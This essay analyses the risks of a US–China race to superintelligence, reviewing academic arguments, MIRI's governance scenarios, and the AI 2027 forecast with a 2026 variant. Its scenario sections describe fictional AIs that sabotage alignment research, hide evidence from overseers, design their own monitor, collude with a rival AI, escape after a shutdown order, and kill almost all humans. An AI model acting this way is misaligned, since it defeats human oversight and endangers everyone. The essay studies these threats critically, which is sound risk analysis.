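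Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger is large because it has five separate sources. A misaligned AGI might take power, or a small group might use an obedient one to do so. A rival might start a preventive war. Rapid changes might accumulate until society breaks down, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer reclaim them. These possibilities depend on different assumptions, so dismissing one does not rule out the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

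Several of these dangers would exist even if the countries developed AGI slowly, so only the risk that a race adds counts against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race adds a lot, because a country in a hurry has less time to test its systems and adapt to them, but they do not measure how much.

### Would the winner dominate, and would the loser attack?

Both sides of the debate have to say how much the winner would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports this view. He mentions that Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through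 could have destroyed three cities. The country leading in AI would need a much more reliable defense than that before it could ignore a nuclear power.

Espionage is another problem for the idea of lasting dominance. If China can copy American AI as easily as Aschenbrenner and the Harrises believe, winning the race might give America an advantage for only a few weeks. This is why they want to secure the labs first, but their case for racing then depends on their confidence in security that nobody has yet built.

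Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop computer research that looks harmless would be an enormous risk. They think war becomes much more likely if one country can see that the other's AI is undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller change in the balance of power than an intelligence explosion could bring. Later work on preventive sabotage examines whether threats to attack a rival's AI programme could keep the peace.

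These doubts help the case for racing less than they first appear to. If China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they have little reason to attack an American project, but they also have little reason to build a rival one, so the Americans could take their time. If Aschenbrenner is right that Beijing will "wake up", China will start its own project and gain a reason to attack the American one at the same time.

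War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that satellites can count missiles but can't measure AI abilities, which even developers measure badly. Each government might overrate its own systems, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its weapons, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win. A government could also fire first because it wrongly believed the other side was about to destroy its nuclear weapons.

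The other two risks in their title are that China might overtake America, since racing does not guarantee winning, and that humans might lose control of superintelligence. On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power may not gain it, however. A long American lead would still help reduce this risk, but only if the American project could recognise a misaligned system. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a project might spend its six months on tests and learn little.

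### MIRI's four scenarios

There are options besides a national project and doing nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, compares four possibilities. MIRI's Technical Governance Team rated each for four kinds of catastrophe, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or a permanent dictatorship.

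| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" and later halt advanced AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The United States runs a national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments regulate private companies lightly | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

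The off switch is the set of laws, inspectors and technical controls that would let governments jointly stop AI development if they chose to. MIRI thinks countries that disagree about the danger could still build this off switch, because the same controls would help against terrorists. After a halt, researchers might need decades before they could safely continue.

The national project would limit misuse because a single guarded programme keeps powerful AI away from terrorists. MIRI's team lists seven things the project would have to do: keep its lead, stop the technology from spreading, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Even with an independent 90 percent chance at each, its chance of achieving all seven would be below half. A long lead would help with several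 at once, so the true figure could be higher.

The ratings are the team's judgements and are not based on probability estimates. The team believes that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control, which largely explains the first column. A reader more hopeful about alignment could lower two of the "high" ratings in that column, but would still have to address a national project's high ratings for war and lock-in.

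The table's ratings also favor the halt over the alternatives, because they assume countries have achieved one, and the difficulty of doing so appears separately. A fair comparison would have to include the chance that a government tries for a halt and fails, which would leave it in one of the other three rows, possibly with less of a lead.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It sets out four priorities and seven safety features for such a project, leaving aside whether the project is wise.

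### The problem of one-sided restraint

Defenders of a project reply mainly that if America holds back and China does not, America gives up its lead and gets no safety in return. This is the bottom row of the payoff table, where a country faces the dangers of a race it isn't in. Aschenbrenner adds that American companies' caution would not help if thieves had already taken their model weights, because the world would then depend on how careful China and North Korea were.

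Harris and Harris concede that a national project would invite China to speed up and to attack the project. But they think the race is happening anyway, since China already spies on American labs and has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure. They doubt a project could make Beijing try much harder, and they expect sabotage to be just as likely if private companies stay in charge. However, the spending alone does not show that China is racing to superintelligence, because a country would want data centres for ordinary commercial AI too. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

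Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present a technical argument for going fast, though they reject its conclusion. Safety findings from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do safety research themselves. If so, a pause would delay the research it was meant to allow time for. But going fast only helps if a developer uses its best models for safety research before building the next one, and a developer in a close race has the least time to do that.

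The critics mostly don't ask America to stop alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that China is certain to race and think American behaviour affects what China does. A public programme "dedicated to racing" would give Beijing strong evidence that restraint was pointless. An official programme would change less if American companies' behaviour led China to the same conclusion anyway.

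A country that holds back only as long as its rival does needs a way to verify what the rival is doing. Harris and Harris want the national project to develop chips that can prove how their owners are using them, which could make an agreement enforceable without trust. They expect this to take years at a normal pace and hope that advanced AI will speed it up. MIRI's team wants governments to build such controls before the most dangerous systems exist, since a project that waits for its own AI to invent them will already have gone much of the way toward building those systems.

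## AI 2027: how stolen weights shape the race

Supporters and critics of a national project mostly agreed that China could steal American AI. *AI 2027* sets such a theft in February 2027 and follows its effects month by month until the leading American company has to choose between racing on and slowing down. The AI Futures Project does not endorse many of the choices governments and companies make in the scenario.

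### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the compute and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them livelier. Lifland described this division of labour on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

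The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next. When the team reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI technology and on governance. The exercises forced the team to be more concrete than people usually are about this subject.

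Lifland told AXRP that an author who always picks the most likely next event ends up with a story that has too few surprises. A surprising event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month would never appear in such a story, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years. The team therefore included some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more.

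The title year was the one the authors thought most likely, not their median. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming of a leading AI company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. The team kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The earlier date favours America, because the authors expect its advantage in chips to shrink over time.

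### China before the theft

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain, which leads in America, and DeepCent, which leads in China. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain and DeepCent both want AI that speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of all progress. The other half comes from more compute, which grows at its usual pace, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

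In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's stock of chips has doubled in a year to the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The AI Futures Project estimates that slightly more than half of the 1.5 million added came from the Chinese company Huawei and 30 percent from smugglers.

China's leader then decides to nationalise AI research. Companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share models and data centres too. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where researchers will eventually live as well as work. Some Party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips.

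Centralisation helps China with compute, but its researchers still work with weaker AI assistants than OpenBrain's. Chinese intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal a model's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they have to decide when to act. Stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's model in 2026, would already help, and a later model would help more, but by then OpenBrain might have made the theft impossible. The agencies wait, and in January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples its pace of algorithmic progress.

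### What the security forecast assumes

*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) applies RAND's five security levels separately to model weights and algorithmic secrets, with a numerical test for each. To reach a level for weights, a company needs a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from copying them within two months. For secrets, it needs the same chance of stopping the attacker from getting a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes (a few pages of text) of the past month's research.

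| Date | OpenBrain: weights | OpenBrain: secrets | OpenBrain staff leaking secrets | DeepCent: weights | DeepCent: secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SL2 | SL1 | 5 | SL0 | SL0 |
| December 2025 | SL2 | SL2 | 10 | SL1 | SL0 |
| December 2026 | SL3 | SL2 | 20 | SL3 | SL1 |
| April 2027 | SL3 | SL3 | 3 | SL4 | SL2 |
| August 2027 | SL4 | SL3 | 1 | SL4 | SL4 |
| December 2027 | SL5 | SL5 | 0 | SL5 | SL4 |

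When China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's security can keep out crime syndicates but not a leading state. The attackers get onto the servers using an insider's access, with or without the insider's cooperation, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Russia tries at about the same time but fails because it spent too little on placing spies. Russia also regularly steals algorithmic secrets, but it gains little from them because it has no large AI project.

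The theft of secrets begins years before the theft of the weights and continues for months after it, because limits on outgoing data slow down the theft of weights but not of a few pages of text. Dean compares one kilobyte of secrets with two terabytes of weights and puts the ratio at about a million, but those figures give two billion. About 2,000 OpenBrain employees know the important methods by the end of 2026. Many could reproduce them from memory, and a rival can get them legally by hiring one of these people.

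The number of leaking employees is a guess based on history. Dean starts from a rate of 0.5 percent, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, and doubles it by 2026. Because AI then does most of the research, OpenBrain needs fewer people and can cut access sharply. In May 2027 the government demands security clearances for everyone who works on the models. One spy, who isn't a Chinese national, remains until officials wiretap the staff in August.

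Dean supports the forecast of a theft with a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, in which 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. People who attend such a workshop probably worry about theft more than most, and the question did not mention China or 2027. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that security staff at the companies had told him China had probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it really wanted. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks competition stops the companies from adopting stricter measures, such as keeping research teams apart.

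The evidence that America would notice the theft is weaker. In a second poll, in January 2025, about ten participants gave a 47 percent chance that the government would learn of a theft within a month. Dean raised this slightly, reasoning that officials would be paying more attention by 2027. In the story, OpenBrain's monitoring system catches the transfer as it happens, and this discovery leads to the American retaliation and the new security measures. If nobody had noticed, China could have used the same route again for the next model.

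The same group gave a 42 percent chance that the Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean again adjusted upward, to fit a story in which AI improves quickly and the government gets involved. The SL5 entries for December 2027 therefore follow partly from the plot and can't independently support it.

### From the theft to September 2027

The White House adds soldiers and intelligence officers to OpenBrain's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage. By now the Tianwan site holds 40 percent of China's AI compute, and its operators have cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

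The theft briefly brings China almost level. By Dean's estimates, OpenBrain's multiplier in April 2027 is 5 and DeepCent's is 4. DeepCent's chips come from several makers and have long been hard to run together. The stolen model, Agent-2, is good at the extensive programming and testing needed to fix this, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

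OpenBrain has meanwhile built Agent-3, which can do all the company's programming, and it still has about twice DeepCent's compute. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August, when DeepCent's is only 10. China is then two months behind. Its last spy has given it the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but from then on it has to train its own models. The lead is much shorter in months than it was in 2026, but each month now brings far more progress.

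AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds to the many readers who thought the scenario underrated China. It estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and forecasts that these shares will stay about the same through 2027. But the American chips are spread across many companies. If China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one project while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, the American advantage is at most two to one rather than five to one.

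Washington could undo the effect of China's centralisation. In the story, US officials draw up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, but they hold it in reserve in case the lead is in danger. If America centralised early in the scenario, its lead would therefore be much longer, even with the same spying and theft.

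The team's answer on talent depends on its model of AI research, in which having a thousand times as many excellent researchers speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 25, because they run short of compute for experiments. If that is right, having two to four times as many human researchers would hardly help China. If compute limits research less than the team thinks, China's talent would matter more, but the intelligence explosion would also be faster, and a lead would become dangerous sooner.

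The gap is no wider because good methods leak to both countries within about a year. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and anyone can learn something about a model by using it. The reply puts China three to six months behind through 2028, while the scenario itself has it only two months behind in August and September 2027.

The date of the intelligence explosion matters even more to this part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project expects America's slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 unless enforcement of export controls improves, and it thinks China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s. Lifland's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, so a reader who accepts the team's view of chips but uses his median instead of 2027 should expect a much closer race than the one in the story, even without a theft.

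The reply also recommends that people who care about beating China make enforcing the chip controls their first priority, and says that a few hundred million dollars could decide the race. This recommendation does not follow from the forecast alone. The team itself would prefer both countries to stop racing and agree on rules.

By August both governments in the scenario are considering force. The Pentagon prepares plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, whose factories still make more than 80 percent of America's AI chips, while doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights. China is also interested in an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but American diplomats reject its approaches because they would rather try to increase their lead.

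Speaking only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander warns that if China expects in this period to reach superintelligence three months after America, it may strike American data centres first. Critics saw the same danger in a national project. He thinks this pressure leads, at best, to a deal. The pressure depends on China seeing the American lead clearly and in time, which its spies make possible in the story. Better American security might therefore reduce the pressure to attack, or it might leave Beijing unsure of the lead and assuming the worst.

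Before September, the two countries attack each other only with cyberattacks. Dean estimates that American attacks slow DeepCent's research by 3 percent in April and 10 percent in August, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain's by no more than 3 percent. Participants in the January poll thought that to gain an extra month's lead within three months, America would need AI that could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's could. Dean puts this ratio at 4 in August and 50 in December, when DeepCent's slowdown reaches 40 percent. If attackers need a smaller advantage than the poll suggests, both projects could spend much of 2027 repairing damage.

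### Would China steal only once?

After publication, an online commenter called it naive to think that a state with spies inside the company would get the weights only once or twice. The commenter also asked about distillation. In the story, that route is limited for several months because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and gives customers only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July.

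One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been close. The team settled on one theft for two main reasons. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another one harder and, above all, slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it had less to gain from a costly operation.

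In the scenario's notes, Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections leading out of its data centres, so the AI Futures Project estimates that a theft like the first would take more than three months. China could still mount a much larger operation, of the kind SL5 describes, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see it coming. Readers may doubt that confidence, since the agencies did not prevent the first theft.

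A reviewer of a draft of the scenario disagreed with the outcome and guessed that China would steal the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights as well. Developers were moving towards smaller models that gain more of their ability in later training, and a thief might be able to compress the valuable part. Limits on outgoing data protect a model only if it is large. If a thief needed a tenth of the data, a three-month operation would take nine days.

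Others debated whether a company could secure its models at all. Models that serve customers have to run in data centres connected to the internet. One commenter suggested doing the most advanced research on separate, protected servers, and another replied that building them would halt the company's training for months or even years. AI 2027 assumes a less disruptive solution, in which OpenBrain closes most connections but keeps monitored links between the data centres that train its models.

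The reviewer also pointed out that OpenBrain builds only three important models before its security becomes very strong in December 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three. But an intelligence explosion this fast leaves time for only a few months-long operations. A slower one would give spies more chances and OpenBrain more time to improve its security.

The second reason AI 2027 gives for a single theft looks weak given the pace of progress in the scenario. Two months is a short time to wait for a model, but in the summer of 2027 OpenBrain makes almost three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, so China would have a great deal to gain from skipping the wait.

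### How long the leader could pause

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging their alignment work. They want to go back to using Agent-3 until they understand what is wrong. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind.

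OpenBrain could pause for roughly 3.5 months before losing its two-month lead, by an illustrative calculation that does not appear in the scenario. Its multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, an average of about 17.5, so the lead is worth about 2 × 17.5 = 35 months of progress at the ordinary pace. If OpenBrain stops and DeepCent continues at 10 times that pace, DeepCent needs 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5 months to catch up.

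In general, the longest possible pause is the lead in months, multiplied by the leader's average speed during those months and divided by the follower's speed during the pause. If both move at the same constant speed, a two-month lead allows a two-month pause. OpenBrain can pause for longer than its lead because it has recently been faster than DeepCent is now.

The faster DeepCent works, the less time OpenBrain has to pause. At 20 times the ordinary pace, DeepCent would catch up in less than two months. It would also take less than two months if its multiplier grew at a steady rate from 10 in August to 200 in December, the figure Dean gives for the version of the story in which the race continues. Leaked secrets could also shorten the pause, since a follower who knows which ideas worked can skip the experiments that failed. If tighter chip controls held DeepCent to five times the ordinary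 pace, OpenBrain would instead have seven months.

If China stole Agent-4, OpenBrain would lose its lead as soon as DeepCent had the model running well. That took DeepCent about a month with Agent-2. OpenBrain would still have more compute, but it could no longer pause without falling behind. China would also have a copy of the model that OpenBrain's researchers suspected of working against them.

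OpenBrain's American competitors are less of an obstacle to a pause than DeepCent is. In July they release models that approach OpenBrain's January models, so they are about six months behind, and the White House could order them to stop. It has no such power over DeepCent, which the theft has brought closer to OpenBrain than any of them. The value of a pause also depends on how much the safety team could achieve in 3.5 months. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues tried for a while to write a good ending in which two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but found it very hard to make the geopolitics realistic.

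## AI 2027: the choice to race or slow down, and later variants

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* the safety team's memo about Agent-4. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials to decide whether the company may keep using the model. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings to AI 2027, one for each way the vote could go.

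The evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes often give false alarms, and each odd result could have an innocent explanation.

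The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model nobody should trust. Their opponents answer that DeepCent is only two months behind. America could keep its lead during a pause only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme. The chief executive suggests more safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

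### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear, but the model is still misaligned. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees no evidence that would alarm it.

By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader understands that America could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

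A month earlier in the story, officials argued for continuing because the lead was too short to risk. Now they argue against a deal because the lead is longer. This should worry people who want a long lead so that America has time to be careful, because the officials treat any lead as a reason to go on.

According to the AI Futures Project, December 2027 was the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, so the Chinese offer came just in time. But a treaty that only stopped the training of new models might not have been enough. Agent-5 was already in use and had largely designed the system that was supposed to monitor it, so the two countries would have had to switch off existing models too.

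In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments open special economic zones where AIs run the factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese model, recognises Agent-5's plan because it would do the same. Despite their different goals, the two agree to support each other against the humans.

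In 2029 the two countries sign a treaty to end the arms build-up. Each replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a system that the two AIs designed together and that is supposed to help both nations flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips, and China goes through a similar procedure. The monitors can check which model the chips run but not its goals, and the two AIs, which are misaligned, have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

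### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of the model. The copies contradict each other because they can no longer coordinate their answers. Agent-4 turns out to have been hiding what it learned about the inner workings of AI models so that it could align its successor to itself.

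OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, a plan officials had held in reserve since the summer. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, which makes the slowdown feasible for America.

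China now expects to fall far behind. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but reach no agreement. The AI Futures Project says the main problem is political, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. But neither is convinced that monitoring would catch cheating, and better technology might have helped with that. According to the scenario's notes, a hidden data centre with 5 percent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast, so some cheating would be tolerable for a while.

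DeepCent's staff suspect their model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4. They cannot slow down without falling further behind, so Beijing picks an alignment method that seems quick and light on resources, and it fails. The American slowdown has put China in the position OpenBrain was in that October, but China has fewer alignment experts and much less compute.

America does not stay cautious for long. In February 2028 the President's AI adviser, Safer-3, lays out three options: holding back, racing hard or making a deal. The President chooses to race, reasoning that if China goes to war, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. In April OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though nobody could have known this for certain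 because AIs had written most of the tests.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and instead agree to use tests that Safer-4 has designed, with their own older models building and running them. DeepCent-2 passes the tests.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China and wants resources in space. Safer-4 is stronger and gets most of them, and DeepCent-2 agrees to help overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more. The AIs also draft a public peace treaty, and Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret bargain. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, its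 AIs sabotage the government's response, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that America controls.

In the hopeful ending, China signs a treaty that helps to destroy its government, and the White House knows about the secret terms. The Intelligence Rising facilitators wanted the two sides to promise not to do this to each other. A Chinese official who read this ending would have good reason to distrust any agreement that American AI had helped to design. Few readers in China may have encountered the issue, since *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that coverage often softened or removed mentions of DeepCent, Chinese espionage and betrayal by AI.

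Americans' own freedom is not assured either, because a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the President, controls Safer-4. According to the scenario's notes, the committee might hand its power back to Congress and the public, or might use it to end democracy.

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it asked what would most likely have left humans in control from the same starting point. It thinks the vote to slow down was the better choice, but calls that ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. Instead of either ending, it recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

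### Would the race ending be safe without China?

Agent-4 would be misaligned even without the rivalry with China. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, and OpenBrain could not tell whether it was actually honest. The rivalry matters mainly because it affects how people respond to the warning signs.

Without China, the committee would have lost its best argument for continuing and might well have paused. But OpenBrain would still have had American competitors, and its leaders would still have risked losing power by pausing. If they had continued, the result would probably have been the same, because Agent-5 gains control by being useful and trusted, and it cares more about certainty than speed. The supposed Chinese threat allows it to get weapons and factories quickly. Ordinary demand for robots would have supplied the factories more slowly, giving people more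 time to notice something wrong.

If China had instead been 12 months behind, DeepCent would have had to repeat a year of OpenBrain's work with about half the compute. That would probably have taken at least a year unless it could steal models or methods. In the slowdown ending, the safety researchers need about three months after the vote to produce an aligned model, Safer-2. With a 12-month lead, they could have done this without taking over other companies' compute, and then spent months checking Safer-4.

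That assumes the committee would have used the time, but in November it refused to. It also assumes China would have tolerated being so far behind. In the slowdown ending, Beijing considers war because it expects an insurmountable American lead, and a year's lead during an intelligence explosion might look insurmountable.

The extinction in AI 2027's race ending requires misaligned AI, but the US–China rivalry is dangerous by itself. If Agent-4 had been aligned and China still two months behind, OpenBrain's AI would not have killed everyone, but the two countries might still have gone to war, and DeepCent's model might still have been misaligned. The AI Futures Project expects any race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or the effective surrender of the weaker side.

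### Three American companies instead of one

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two main changes: the American companies NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are close behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back. Its author, a participant in the MATS research training programme, wrote it with a lot of help from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

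| | AI 2027, slowdown ending | 2026 variant |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's American rivals | Three to nine months behind | One month behind at the start of 2027 |
| China before it steals Agent-2 | About six months behind | More than six months behind |
| Thefts of OpenBrain's weights | One, which OpenBrain detects | Two, the second undetected |
| Agent-4's response to being shut down | It does not resist | It escapes and seeks allies |
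| Share of space that misaligned AIs receive | The smaller part | 75 percent |

The second change answers an objection from Wei Dai, who argued online soon after AI 2027 came out that Agent-4 ran OpenBrain's cybersecurity and so should have seen the shutdown coming and acted. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the debate, Kokotajlo replied at the time that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at politics, that the committee might have acted before Agent-4 could react, and that an escape would have been very risky. In his comments on the variant, he admits that Agent-4's passivity was a flaw.

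In the new version, close competition pushes the American companies to release powerful AI early, because they need revenue and investment. While updating a hospital network's medication software, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The deaths alarm the public months before the memo about Agent-4 leaks, and both the companies and Congress do more about safety. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute it devotes to safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain stays at 3 percent.

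Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and covers up the evidence. In China it allies with DeepCent's misaligned model and makes that model far more capable. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and by November China is ahead, though the US had led by more than six months earlier in the year. This kind of theft is more worrying than the one in AI 2027, because limits on outgoing data do little if the AI that enforces them is helping the thief.

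Agent-4 escapes onto servers around the world, publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran. America offers 15 percent of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors search for Agent-4, and many sign up. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America keeps advancing its AI.

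By then the President has moved most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose model, Elara-3, is aligned. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises a deal because the misaligned AIs making them do not fear retaliation as humans do. Those AIs are willing to settle too, because they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. Under the deal, they get three-quarters of space, and Elara-3 keeps the rest for America and its allies.

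The public part of this deal is a real pause. At the start of 2028, governments switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between most of the remaining chips until they can install better verification. The economy suffers badly. The treaty holds, but the author thought a collapse into world war was just as plausible, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar events in the project's exercises.

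The variant cannot isolate the effect of the number of companies, because its author also made alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent. Having more companies raises both the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned one. If each of three companies had an independent 40 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 78 percent, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be 94 percent. Companies that use similar methods and data are more likely to succeed or fail together.

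All three stories end with AIs from rival countries designing Consensus-1. The variant's author was surprised to reach this ending again, but he had taken the idea from AI 2027, so the shared ending is hardly independent evidence that AIs would behave this way.

### Criticism of the geopolitics

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he also doubts that China would suddenly start taking AGI seriously in 2026. He expects its leaders to be content to follow America closely, and to steal research methods rather than expose their best spies to get a model's weights.

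Harms doesn't think this makes China weaker. He suggests that by August 2027 it might be level with America or even ahead, because it would have merged its AI companies while the American ones still distrusted each other. If so, by the October vote America would have no lead to lose by pausing, but officials might be even less willing to consider it. Harms imagines the White House responding to reports of a Chinese lead by forcing American companies to work together.

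The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of even a few months becomes a large gap in ability. This is a reason to expect one company to pull ahead, but to argue that the company will be American, the project relies on its forecast that America will have more compute. The 2026 variant accepts Harms's point about American companies but still has China starting well behind.

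Another critic, Yitzi, wrote a version in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that something like this could happen, and gave such shocks as one reason its median dates were later than 2027. A delay would also affect the rivalry, since the project expects China to be in a strong position by the 2030s.

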